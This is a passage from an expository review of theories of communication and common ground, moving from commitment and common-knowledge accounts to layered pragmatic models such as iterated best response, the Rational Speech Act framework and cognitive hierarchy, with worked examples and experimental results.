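Harris, who defends the Gricean view that communication works through the recognition of intentions, doubts that commitments can influence anyone who is unaware of them. In his main example, adapted here to the office, the assistant says that the reports are ready and the manager accepts it, but through some shared delusion both come to think the assistant said they were *not* ready. Nothing in Geurts's theory seems to cancel the original commitment, so it would still be common ground. Yet the manager cancels her meeting, and the assistant isn't surprised. They act on their beliefs about the commitment, and the commitment itself has no effect on what they do.

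Harris also objects that Geurts counts a speech act as performed only once it is accepted. A speaker should be able to mean something without getting it across, for example when the listener misses an implicature. Geurts could reply that the speaker in such a case has only attempted the act. But to attempt something is to act on an intention, so this reply reintroduces intentions.

Harris prefers to derive the commitments from the intentions. Two people baking a cake together intend their plans to fit. If one tells the other to cream the butter while secretly planning to do it himself, he has undermined a plan he claimed to share, and she is entitled to reproach him. An assertion commits the speaker for a similar reason, because people who exchange information share the aim of learning something and not being misled. If the speaker was only pretending to share that aim, Harris explains the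 fault as ordinary deception.

Geurts's encyclopedia article, published five years later, partly answers these objections. He holds that people normally keep track of the commitments that matter to them in practice, so mutual commitment comes with a few levels of mutual belief by default. He now regards the two approaches as complementary. When Fred says "I'll mow the lawn", Wilma learns both what he intends and what she can hold him to, and a complete theory would have to cover both.

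This conclusion seems right, but it limits how much the theorem can help with the regress. The theorem assumes that the manager has taken the assistant's word and that they share a commitment, so she must already have decided what he meant. Whether "some" committed him to "not all" depends on how she was entitled to interpret him, and neither Acceptance nor Stacking settles that. The commitment account is therefore a good explanation of what people owe each other once they have understood each other, but it does little to explain how they reach that understanding.

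Developmental psychologists have a different reason to like it. Children talk long before they begin, at about four, to pass the standard tests of whether they understand that other people can have false beliefs. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, describe the trilemma that Richard Breheny drew from this in 2006. It consists of three claims that can't all be true: talking requires thoughts about beliefs, children under four don't have such thoughts, and children under four talk.

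For some years most researchers gave up the second claim, because experiments measuring, for example, where infants look suggested that infants track beliefs much earlier. By 2019 other laboratories had failed to replicate many of these results, and Rakoczy and Behne considered the question open. Harris, writing in the same journal issue, was more confident in the infant studies. The commitment account would allow psychologists to give up the first claim instead. Children could start by joining in the practice of holding people to what they say, and learn to think about nested beliefs through talking.

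One possibility Rakoczy and Behne raise is that people keep the early form of communication for life and use Gricean reasoning only for cases such as indirect speech acts. Commitments would then spare speakers the regress in plain talk, but the regress would return when they leave something unsaid.

### Knowing something together

Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, looks for an account that fits human psychology from the start. She considers two prisoners in separate wings who can escape if both press a button when the bell rings on Sunday. If only one presses, that prisoner faces disaster. Each has found the plans in the prison library. Each then sees camera footage of the other studying the plans, and later sees footage of the other watching footage. Each showing adds a level of knowledge, but both prisoners still have some reason to hesitate. If they had a pair of smuggled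 phones, they could settle the matter at once.

Philosophers usually conclude that the phone call must supply infinitely many levels, but Nagel thinks it is special because the prisoners interact. When they watch footage, however much of it, they only take turns observing each other.

Nagel has two main complaints about accounts that build common knowledge from layers of individual knowledge. The first is that even a few layers of thought about thought take effort, but chatting with friends feels effortless. The second comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that all knowledge needs a margin of safety, so people run out of levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge, as Roman and Columba did with the toy mast. Daniel Greco has replied that economists and linguists rely on common knowledge to explain a great deal, which is a reason to doubt Williamson's premise. Lederman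 doubts that the supposed examples of common knowledge share any psychological feature. Nagel thinks he gives up too soon, since each example would then need its own explanation.

In her own model, people commonly know *p* when they are united in one state of mind, of a type that can have only true contents. She compares this to one person combining sight with other senses, which gives better guidance than the best sense alone. Two people can combine what they know by exchanging matched signals such as eye contact. In a conversation, the speaker chooses something for both to attend to. The addressee decides whether the pair accepts it and signals the decision through nods, murmurs and other responses that linguists call backchannel. Each person registers these responses without the pair making them a topic.

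Nagel attributes the signals' reliability to ordinary learning. Pairs tend to fare well after accepting truths and badly after accepting falsehoods, and people also find it rewarding to satisfy their curiosity. In Nagel's model, a group can do better than its strongest member would alone, whereas if common knowledge consisted of levels of individual knowledge, a group could know together only what its weakest member knew.

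In her model, Sam and Alice are much like the prisoners. Each secretly observes the other, and neither openly acknowledges it, so they know nothing together about what Sam wants, whatever each knows privately.

Like Wilby, Nagel credits two people with one mental state, but she adds a mechanism that could produce it. Clark's point that people act on their own beliefs about the common ground still has some force. If Bob nods politely while thinking of the wrong film, he and Ann aren't united in knowing anything, yet she will carry on as if they were. Nagel can answer that people learn to avoid careless nods because they lead to trouble, which would explain why Ann can usually rely on a nod without examining what Bob believes. This answer is weaker for implicatures. The manager's "okay" sounds the same whether or not she has gathered that some of the reports are unfinished, and if she hasn't,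 neither she nor the assistant can learn from the mistake unless it comes to light later.

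## Modelling speakers and listeners as layers of reasoning

A speaker has to choose her words before a nod can reassure her that the listener has understood. This choice leads to the regress of prediction, because she and the listener each have to predict the other. Linguists and psychologists have built models that start from literal meaning and work out these predictions one layer at a time.

### From "some" to "not all"

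Franke (2011), in *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation*, treats an utterance as a move in a game between speaker and listener. When the assistant tells the manager about the reports, either all of them are ready or only some are. The assistant knows which, but the manager considers the two equally likely. The assistant can say "some" or "all", and both players win if the manager identifies the situation correctly.

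Franke solves such games by *iterated best response*. A best response is the choice that gives a player the best chance of winning, given what he expects the other player to do. The reasoning can start with a listener who doesn't think about the speaker at all.

1. **The literal listener.** If she hears "all", she concludes that all the reports are ready. "Some" is true in both situations, so if she hears it, she guesses.
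2. **The speaker who replies to her.** If all the reports are ready, "all" is sure to succeed, while "some" would succeed only half the time, so he says "all". If only some are ready, "all" would mislead her, so he says "some".
3. **The listener who replies to that speaker.** She knows he would have said "all" if all the reports were ready. So when he says "some", she concludes that some are not.

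A fourth player, a speaker who reasons about the listener in step 3, would make the same choices as the speaker in step 2. A listener who reasoned about this fourth player would interpret messages the same way as the listener in step 3. The players have reached a fixed point, where adding more layers doesn't change what speakers say or how listeners interpret it.

Suppose the assistant said "all" when only some reports were ready and "some" when all were, and the manager understood him that way. They would communicate perfectly, and neither would gain by changing alone, so game theorists would call their pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The normal use of the two words is another Nash equilibrium. Starting from a literal listener, who takes the words at their literal meanings, leads the assistant and the manager to the normal use, just as the coffee bar helped Schelling's couple coordinate.

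Franke also starts the reasoning from a literal *speaker*, who chooses at random among true statements. If only some reports are ready, this speaker has to say "some". If all are ready, he says "some" half the time. "Some" is twice as likely in the first situation, so a manager who expects only the truth from him should already consider "not all" more likely. Franke finds this surprising because it means simple implicatures don't depend on Grice's assumption that speakers try to be informative.

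Franke adds a third situation, in which the assistant doesn't know whether all the reports are ready. If the manager considers all three situations equally likely, she concludes from "some" only that he doesn't believe all the reports are ready. If she considers the third slightly less likely than each of the other two, she concludes that he believes some are unfinished. If she considers it slightly more likely, she concludes that he doesn't know whether they are all ready. The model thus represents Mill's proviso about what the speaker must have known as a probability.

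### An inference that takes more layers

"You may take an apple or a pear" usually conveys that you may take whichever you like. Linguists call this a free choice inference. It doesn't follow from the usual logical meaning of "or", which would make the sentence true even if you could take only an apple. Suppose the speaker could also have said "You may take an apple" or "You may take a pear", and that there are three possibilities for what the rules permit: only apples, only pears, or either.

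The literal listener takes "an apple" to leave two of these situations open and "an apple or a pear" to leave all three open. A speaker who reasons about this listener therefore never uses the longer sentence. He names the permitted fruit, and if either is permitted, he picks one at random. The next listener takes "an apple" to mean that only apples are permitted, since that is the only situation in which he is sure to say it. She can't explain why he would use the longer sentence, so she falls back on its literal meaning.

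If the rules permit either fruit, a speaker who replies to *this* listener can't name just one without misleading her, so he has to use the longer sentence. The next listener, who replies to him, concludes that she may take either. This inference takes two rounds of speaker and listener, whereas "not all" took one. At each layer, Franke's players treat everything the other might do as equally likely. According to Franke, Gerhard Jäger and Christian Ebert's related 2009 model can't derive free choice because it lacks this assumption.

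The same calculation gives the wrong answer for "Martha is in love with Alf or Bert". If the only alternatives are "with Alf" and "with Bert", the model predicts that the sentence conveys that she loves both. Adding "with Alf and Bert" to the alternatives removes this prediction, because a speaker who means both can then say so. In the report example, adding an alternative would remove a correct prediction. If the assistant could also have said "some but not all", the manager could no longer infer "not all" from "some", because the assistant would have had a more exact way to say it. Franke's model doesn't determine which alternatives count, and he relies on intuition to choose plausible ones.

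### The Rational Speech Act model

Franke's players always make the best choice they can see. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model gives every choice a probability instead, so it can predict how strongly people will favour one interpretation. Its basic form has three layers, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, define as follows:

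- Literal listener: *L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × ⟦*u*⟧(*s*)
- Speaker: *S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × [log *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)])
- Listener: *L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*₁(*u* | *s*)

*P*(*s*) is the prior probability of situation *s*, its probability before anybody speaks. ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if utterance *u* is literally true in *s* and 0 if it is false. ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one calculates the right-hand side for every option and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

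The literal listener rules out the situations in which the utterance is false. The speaker prefers utterances that make this listener likely to infer the right situation and have a low cost *C*(*u*), for example because they are short. The rationality parameter α controls how strongly he prefers them. At α = 0 he chooses at random among the true utterances, and as α grows he comes closer to always choosing the best one. The second listener uses Bayes' rule to weigh each situation by its prior probability and by how likely the speaker would be to say *u* in it.

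Scontras and colleagues match three parts of the speaker formula to Grice's maxims. The speaker never chooses a false utterance, because it would give the literal listener no chance of being right (Quality). He favours utterances that are true in fewer situations (Quantity) and those that take less effort to produce (Manner). The basic formula has no separate term for Relation.

In the reports example, the model raises the manager's probability that some are unfinished from 0.5 to 0.75, if α = 1 and neither word carries a penalty. The listener in Franke's model was certain that some were unfinished.

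### Three faces

*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) illustrates the model with a reference game adapted from an experiment by Vogel and colleagues. One face has only a mustache, one has glasses and a mustache, and one has a hat and glasses. The speaker may say one word, "mustache", "glasses" or "hat". In the calculation below, the faces have equal prior probabilities, α is 1 and words have no cost. The speaker therefore chooses each word with probability proportional to the listener's chance of picking the right face after hearing it.

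The literal listener divides her probability equally among the faces that fit the word:

| Word heard | Mustache only | Glasses and mustache | Hat and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mustache" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "glasses" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "hat" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To find the first speaker's choices for a face, take that face's column and divide each number by the column's total. For the face with a hat and glasses, "glasses" has a weight of 0.5 and "hat" a weight of 1, which gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3:

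| Face to describe | "mustache" | "glasses" | "hat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustache only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Glasses and mustache | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Hat and glasses | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The first pragmatic listener reads this table by column. "Glasses" has a probability of 1/2 for one face and 1/3 for another, so she divides her belief between them in the ratio 3 to 2:

| Word heard | Mustache only | Glasses and mustache | Hat and glasses |
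|---|---|---|---|
| "mustache" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "glasses" | 0 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| "hat" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A second speaker replies to this listener. For the face with glasses and a mustache, "glasses" now has a weight of 3/5 and "mustache" only 1/3, because the listener has begun to connect "mustache" with the first face:

| Face to describe | "mustache" | "glasses" | "hat" |
|---|---|---|---|
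| Mustache only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Glasses and mustache | 5/14 | 9/14 | 0 |
| Hat and glasses | 0 | 2/7 | 5/7 |

The second pragmatic listener compares 9/14 with 2/7, or 4/14:

| Word heard | Mustache only | Glasses and mustache | Hat and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mustache" | 14/19 ≈ 0.74 | 5/19 ≈ 0.26 | 0 |
| "glasses" | 0 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 |
| "hat" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first layer of reasoning raises the probability that "glasses" means the face with glasses and a mustache from 0.50 to 0.60, and the second raises it to 0.69. A third would raise it to about 0.75.

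The other settings can matter as much as an extra layer. With α = 2, the first pragmatic listener's probability for the face with glasses and a mustache is already 5/7, or about 0.71. If α stays at 1 but "hat" is awkward to say, with a cost of log 2, or about 0.69, the weight of "hat" is halved, and a speaker describing the face with the hat says "glasses" half the time. The listener then learns nothing from the speaker's avoiding "hat", and her probability stays at 0.50. If there are no word costs but she thinks the face with the hat is twice as likely to come up as either of the others, her probability falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. She still takes the speaker's choice of word into account, but her prior outweighs it.

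### Frank and Goodman's experiment

The RSA model became well known through a one-page article, *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* by Frank and Goodman (2012). They recruited 745 people in the United States online and showed each person one set of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The sets fell into seven types, depending on how many objects shared the target's features.

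Participants distributed bets that added up to 100. One group of 206 bet on the word a speaker would use for a particular object. A second group of 276 imagined that a speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object the speaker meant. Frank and Goodman used this second group's bets, which measured how salient the objects were, as the prior. The remaining 263 people heard a word they knew, such as "blue", and also bet on the object. As with the faces, a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", so with equal priors the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.60.

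The speakers' bets correlated with the model's predictions at *r* = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The salience bets alone barely correlated with the listeners' bets (*r* = 0.19), but when Frank and Goodman combined the salience bets with the speaker formula, the correlation rose to 0.99. Some of those predictions were easy to get right, because anybody who hears "blue" will bet on the blue object if there is only one. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87.

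### How much the literal meaning explains

The article didn't compare these results with a listener who combined the literal meaning with salience and ignored the speaker's choice of words. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* and also examined what the original items could test. In about a third of the items, the word fitted only one object. In about 40%, the word fitted more than one object, but reasoning about the speaker couldn't favour one over another. Only about 17% were like the example of the blue square, where such reasoning singles out one object.

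In their first experiment, 3,374 people took part as speakers, listeners or judges of salience, and each chose a single answer instead of betting. The RSA model's predictions correlated with the listeners' choices at 0.87. The literal listener model did slightly but significantly better, at 0.89. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlations fell to 0.52 for the RSA model and 0.61 for the literal listener.

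The most informative sets, such as one with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, resembled the three faces. With equal priors, the RSA model predicts that 60% of listeners who hear "blue" or "boot" will choose the blue boot. Sikos and colleagues ran three experiments with such sets. In the third, they told participants that the right choice would help disarm a bomb.

| | Chose the blue boot on hearing "blue" | Chose the blue boot on hearing "boot" |
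|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 49% | 46% |
| Second experiment | 64% | 45% |
| Third experiment | 61% | 37% |

The results for "blue" in the last two experiments are close to the prediction, but those for "boot" are not. The average for the two words is near 50% in every experiment, which is what guessing would produce. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to name an object with a noun, so an adjective such as "blue" surprises them and makes them think about why the speaker chose it. The basic model cannot represent this. Qing and Franke found the same contrast in an earlier replication, where 64% of listeners made the predicted choice after a colour word and 35% after a shape word.

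The listeners had good reason to think about the speakers. In the first experiment, 94% of speakers describing the blue mitt said "mitt" and 6% said "blue", while 32% of those describing the blue boot said "blue". A listener who knew these figures and considered the objects equally likely should have given the blue boot a probability of 0.32/0.38, or about 0.84, on hearing "blue". So the experiment supports the speaker half of the model much better than the listener half.

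Salience also hid some of the model's errors. When a set contained two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, reasoning about the speaker should have made listeners who heard "blue" less likely to choose the mitt, because a speaker who meant it could have said "mitt". But 69% of people in the salience task had picked the mitt, the only object that stood out. With that prior, the RSA formula still favours the mitt, at about 58%, but only because the prior outweighs the model's account of the speaker. The literal listener gives the mitt 69%, which is closer to the 79% of listeners who chose it.

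Sikos and colleagues limit their conclusion to games in which people see a single set on a web page, and people may reason more about a speaker they are talking to. They also note that the salience task itself involves some reasoning about speakers, because participants had to think about which object somebody would want to mention. Even so, the original correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that listeners consider what else the speaker could have said.

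### What the players must already share

The models take as given what the words literally mean, which alternatives the speaker is choosing among, how likely each situation is, and that the speaker wants the listener to understand correctly. If the speaker and listener differ about these, an extra layer of reasoning can move the listener's interpretation further from what the speaker meant.

A listener can be wrong about which words the speaker is choosing among. Suppose he can use any of the three words for the faces, but she doesn't realise that he can say "hat". She thinks he would have to say "glasses" for the face with the hat, but would say it only half the time for the face with glasses and a mustache. When she hears "glasses", her probability for the face with the mustache therefore falls to 1/3. A literal listener would have done better, at 1/2. If the speaker knew about her mistake,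 he could allow for it, but then she would have to know that he knew.

Literal meanings have to match in the same way. The first pragmatic listener needs a correct belief about what the speaker expects each word to mean to a literal listener, which is already a belief about the speaker's belief about the listener. Each further layer nests two more beliefs. This nesting is hard to see in the RSA formulas because they use the same meanings at every layer, and so assume that speaker and listener agree at every layer they calculate. In their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), Frank and Goodman stipulate that speaker and listener share a context, a vocabulary and the meanings of its words. Smith, Goodman and Frank (2013), in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, relax part of this assumption with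 a model that combines pragmatic inference with learning what words mean.

Priors are a less obvious case. Frank and Goodman describe salience, which they use as the listener's prior, as part of the common knowledge of speaker and listener. But their speaker formula doesn't include it, so a listener who reasons through one layer can use her own prior even if the speaker doesn't know it. The second speaker does need to know it, because he predicts a listener who uses it.

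The speaker's cooperation needs to be common ground too. If the assistant would rather conceal that every report is ready, his "some" doesn't show that any are unfinished, and the manager will wrongly conclude that some are if she trusts the model. She also needs a rough idea of how carefully he chooses his words, which α represents. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, a study with children and adults as speakers, reports that such beliefs affect how people understand a message.

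Franke treats his assumptions about the players as common belief from the start. So although the layers stop the regress of prediction, the regress of conditions can return in what the players must believe about the game. It is less severe there, because a listener who computes two layers uses only the first few orders of common belief. In a reference game, the players can easily establish much of the rest, since they can see the same faces and have heard the same rules. In ordinary conversation, it is harder to tell which words the other person considered and rejected.

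### A description of the problem, not of the steps

Franke says it would be "ludicrous" to suggest that people explicitly calculate such a sequence for every implicature. He intends his model as an idealised description of what competent speakers and listeners can do, in terms of their reasons. Sikos and colleagues suggest reading the RSA model similarly, as a theory of what an ideal listener should compute. Actual listeners might approximate the answer with less computation, for example by relying on literal meaning and salience. On this reading, we can't predict how long an inference should take from the number of layers in a model.

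Other theories can derive the same interpretations without assuming that people reason about another player. The linguist Danny Fox derives free choice in the grammar, using a silent operator that works much like "only". The operator negates a sentence's alternatives where it can do so consistently and without choosing arbitrarily between them. When it is first applied to "You may take an apple or a pear", it can't negate either "You may take an apple" or "You may take a pear", because there is no reason to negate one rather than the other. But it turns these alternatives into "You may take only an apple" and "You may take only a pear". A second application can negate both of those, so the sentence means that you may take either. Franke argues that his own model explains why a procedure similar to Fox's should work. People could therefore reach the interpretation that mutual prediction would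 justify, even if they don't make those predictions.

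## How many layers are needed and how many people use

A layered model can give different answers at different depths. In the game with three faces, each further layer made the listener a little more confident that "glasses" meant the face with glasses and a mustache. Anyone who uses such a model has to decide how many layers to include, which depends on whether more layers make communication more reliable and on how many layers people compute.

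### What an extra layer improves

More reasoning ought to help speakers and listeners understand each other, and several researchers had concluded from simulations that it always does. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that this is wrong. In the RSA model, each layer improves the sum

*G* = *H* + α × *U*

*U* is the expected utility, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the right meaning, minus the average cost of the words. *H* is the speaker's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choice of word is given the intended meaning. It is highest when the speaker picks words at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues treat high entropy as low effort, because finding the best word every time takes care.

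The proof changes one player at a time. The RSA speaker formula gives the choice probabilities that maximize *G* for a given listener, and Bayes' rule gives the listener that maximizes *G* for a given speaker. So neither step can lower *G*, and because *G* has an upper limit, its value converges as layers are added. It may converge to a local optimum, where no small change would raise *G* but a quite different way of using the words would.

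*U* by itself can fall, because the speaker may give up some utility to gain entropy. The listener's step never lowers *U*, because entropy depends only on the speaker, so she can raise *G* only by understanding him better.

### Why α = 1 matters

Suppose two folders are both blue-green, but one is slightly bluer. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the bluer folder a probability of 0.8, and one who hears "green" gives the greener folder 0.8. The speaker is equally likely to mean either folder, and neither word is harder to say than the other.

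The odds that a word picks out the folder it fits better are 4 to 1, and the speaker formula raises these odds to the power α. With α = 0.5, they fall to 2 to 1, so the speaker says the better word only two-thirds of the time. A listener who knows this trusts the word less than the literal listener did, and the next speaker, who takes her as the audience, says the better word only 59% of the time. Each listener expects a more careless speaker than the previous listener did, until the words convey nothing. With α = 2, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and then 256 to 1, and the players soon understand each other almost perfectly. With α = 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many layers are added.

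Zaslavsky and colleagues prove a general version of this for games with equal priors, no word costs, as many words as meanings, and words that each apply at least slightly to every meaning. If the speaker uses all the words equally often, making them one unit more informative raises *U* by one unit and lowers *H* by one unit. Because *G* counts the gain α times and the loss once, it changes by α − 1 units. So when α is below 1, *G* is highest if the speaker chooses words at random, and when α is above 1, it is highest if he has a separate word for each meaning. In a simulation with graded versions of the words for the three faces, deeper reasoning lowered expected utility at α = 0.9 and raised it at α = 1.2.

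Communication doesn't collapse into pure guesswork when some words are false of some meanings. In the original game, for example, players can't use "hat" for a face without one. But if α is below 1, they still end up understanding each other less well than they would with α at 1 or above.

Even when extra layers help, they may help slowly. With α = 1, the probability that "glasses" means the face with glasses and a mustache takes ten layers to reach about 0.90, whereas with α = 2 it passes 0.99 after three layers.

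### One layer or five

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of an online experiment that Vogel and colleagues published in 2014. Participants saw three objects and a speaker's message, and chose the object they thought the speaker meant. The objects and messages had the same structure as the three faces and their words.

They tested the standard RSA model and their own variant, in which the speaker favours words he already uses often. The variant measures effort by how much information the words carry about the meaning, instead of by entropy. The difference matters when one word, such as "friend", fits every face. With α = 0.5, the standard speaker uses all the words almost equally often, while the variant's speaker says "friend" every time, which seems a more natural way to save effort.

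For both models, the fit to people's choices improved over the first few layers and then worsened, except in the variant with α = 1, because it settles immediately. The standard model fitted best at depth 1 (α = 0.9, correlation 0.98), and the variant at depth 5 (α = 1.2, correlation 0.97).

This is evidence that people's average answers don't look like the result of very deep reasoning, but not that people compute only one layer. The best versions of the two models predict similar listeners, even though one uses five times as many layers as the other. A higher α can also have much the same effect as an extra layer, as in the example of the three faces.

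The correlations don't separate the models well either, because almost any model would score well. A listener's answers in this game fill a table with nine cells, and the literal meanings alone fix five of them. With α = 1, the literal listener's table and the first pragmatic listener's table correlate at 0.96.

### Differences between people

An average across participants may also fail to describe any one of them. To study individuals, Franke and Degen (2016, *Reasoning in Reference Games*) gave each participant many sets of objects. The objects were robots and monsters with hats or scarves. The speaker could send a picture of a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat or a blue hat, but had no message for a robot or a scarf.

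In a "simple" set, the listener might see a robot with a red hat and a green monster with a red hat, and receive the message "red hat". The robot is the better choice because a speaker who meant the monster could have sent "green monster", while one who meant the robot had no other message available.

In a complex set, she might see a green monster with a red hat, a green monster with a blue hat and a robot with a red hat, and receive "green monster". A speaker who meant the monster with the blue hat should have sent "blue hat", which fits nothing else. For the monster with the red hat, both "green monster" and "red hat" leave a literal listener with two candidates. The monster with the red hat is therefore the better choice, but only if the speaker thinks about which message will work. A speaker who picked true messages at random would send "green monster" half the time for either monster.

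Franke and Degen analysed 51 listeners, who made the better choice in 77% of simple sets and 57% of complex ones. They then estimated how many people belonged to each of three types. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, report the estimated shares:

| Whom the listener reasons about | Simple sets | Complex sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
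| Nobody (a literal listener) | Guesses | Guesses | About 30% |
| A speaker who picks true messages at random | Better choice | Guesses | About 56% |
| A speaker who picks the message that works best for a literal listener | Better choice | Better choice | About 14% |

Only the listener in the last row computes a full layer of the RSA model. If nobody made mistakes, this mixture of people would make the better choice in 85% of simple sets and 57% of complex ones. The observed rate for complex sets is also 57%, and lapses of attention could explain why the observed rate for simple sets is below 85%.

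The standard RSA model, which puts everybody in the last row, still correlated at 0.997 with the average choices in Franke and Degen's two experiments, one with listeners and one with speakers. With enough noise and a measure of salience, a population in which few people compute a full layer can look like one in which everybody does so imperfectly. When Franke and Degen compared the models on individual listeners' choices, the mixture model was clearly better, even after allowing for its greater flexibility. Most of their speakers, however, did seem to think about which message would work for a literal listener.

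People differ in similar ways when the inference concerns a sentence. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites an experiment on scalar implicatures in which Heyman and Schaeken found that some participants consistently drew the inference, some consistently took the words literally, and some did neither consistently.

These types may not be fixed abilities. Duff and colleagues note that people perform close to chance on complex sets in short studies and somewhat better in long ones. They propose that people begin with an easy strategy and try a harder one only when the easy one seems to fail. A computer simulation of this idea reproduced the known differences between individuals. In a new experiment, people who spent longer looking for ways to do a task also did better at the reference game, although some results didn't match the simulation's exact predictions.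 Franke and Degen's listeners showed no improvement over 66 trials, which is harder to reconcile with the proposal. If the proposal is right, a reference game measures how much reasoning people consider worth the effort, and they may be capable of more.

People might make more effort with a live partner. Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018), in *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, had pairs of people identify an object together online. One player could see a letter on each object and the other a digit, and they took turns sending messages of one or two words. A model with one layer of pragmatic reasoning predicted the players' moves better than a literal one, by 0.21 in average log-likelihood per move. Letting the model plan one turn further ahead improved its predictions by only 0.05. Khani and colleagues didn't report results for deeper layers, so their study shows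 that including some pragmatic reasoning helps predict a live exchange, but not how many layers would predict it best.

### Guessing what others will guess

Economists have estimated depth of reasoning in games that don't involve language. In the best-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should pick more than 67, because two-thirds of the average can't exceed that. If everyone sees this, nobody should pick more than 45, and so on down to 0. In experiments, the average is usually between 20 and 35.

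Such results suggest that people reason for a few steps and then stop. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 player picks at random, and each higher-level player chooses the best reply to the level just below. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33 and picks about 22.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed one assumption. In their *cognitive hierarchy*, a player who takes two steps expects to meet some people who take one step and some who take none. She knows the relative sizes of these two groups but assumes that nobody else takes two or more steps. The number of steps players take in the model follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average.

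Across 24 sets of data from the number game, the median estimate of the average number of steps was 1.61. At that value, about 20% of players take no steps, 32% take one, 26% take two and 22% take three or more. A player who takes two steps expects the others to average about 40 and picks about 26, which is higher than the level-k model predicts. Averages between 1 and 2 also fitted the data from nearly a hundred other games.

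In the model, players who have taken many steps of reasoning have a reason to stop. One more step would barely change their beliefs, so they would make the same choices and gain nothing. Camerer and colleagues also mention evidence that people with better working memory reason slightly further.

Estimates from the number game don't translate directly into layers of reasoning in conversation. Players in the game compete, while a speaker and listener succeed together. Someone who picks 22 may be able to reason down to 0 but doubt that anyone else will, so a player's choice reflects both how deeply they can reason and how deeply they expect others to. A level-0 player also picks numbers at random, whereas even a literal listener knows what the words mean and so starts much closer to the right answer.

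In another of the games, players decide at the same moment whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is very close to the number the market can hold, even the first time people play. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts this when players average one or two steps of reasoning, because players who think at different depths make different choices that roughly balance out. A group can therefore reach the result that unlimited reasoning would produce, even though none of its members has thought that far.

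### Inferring depth from behaviour

The parameter α represents mistakes as noise, regardless of how hard a good word was to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead explains mistakes as the result of reasoning that stops too soon. A person's inference budget is the number of steps they compute before they act. Nobody can observe this budget, so the model has to infer it.

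The method works as follows.

1. Calculate what a speaker would say after no layers, after one layer, and so on up to some maximum. Each layer builds on the previous one, so calculating the deepest also yields all the others.
2. Give each group of people a set of probabilities for the different depths.
3. Average the predictions for the different depths, weighted by these probabilities.
4. Adjust the probabilities, and the rest of the model, until the average best matches what the people did.

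Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated maze-searching agents with known budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a model that relied on noise.

Jacob and colleagues then applied the method to 948 games, each about 50 rounds long, in which a human speaker described one of three colours to a human listener in ordinary English. They divided the pairs into six groups by how often each pair won. Using the method, they estimated that the speakers in the weakest group were entirely literal and those in stronger groups were a mixture of literal and pragmatic. When they divided the rounds by difficulty instead, they found pragmatic speakers only in the rounds where the colours were hardest to tell apart.

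These patterns are plausible, but the models' predictions give little reason to prefer one account to another. A literal model identified the speaker's colour in 83.3% of cases, and a model with exactly one layer did so in 83.0%. With groups based on skill, the budget model scored 84.0% and the noise model 83.9%. With groups based on difficulty, the budget model scored 82.7% and the noise model 83.5%. Successful speakers may have chosen words as if they had thought about the listener, but a larger colour vocabulary could have produced the same words.

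Jacob and colleagues could better check what the budgets mean in chess, where they inferred longer searches for stronger players and for games that allowed more time per move, as expected if the budget reflects actual thinking. They had no comparable data on speakers under different time limits.

### Asking what "we" should do

People might also need few layers because they can use the situation to work out what the words leave open. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea in a model called the Imagined We. If someone at a table shouts "the glass!", you move the glass that is about to fall off your side. You don't consider the glass next to her, because she would have saved that one herself.

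In the model, each person imagines a single planner who directs both of them towards a shared goal, using only the information they share. Each person has their own version of the planner, and the two versions may differ slightly, so unlike Wilby's and Nagel's accounts, the model doesn't need a mental state that literally belongs to two people.

Stacy and colleagues tested it with two simulated players on a grid. Only the signaller knows which item is the target. She can walk to it, name its colour or its shape, or give up. Both players get 8 points if either reaches the target, and both lose 1 point for every step.

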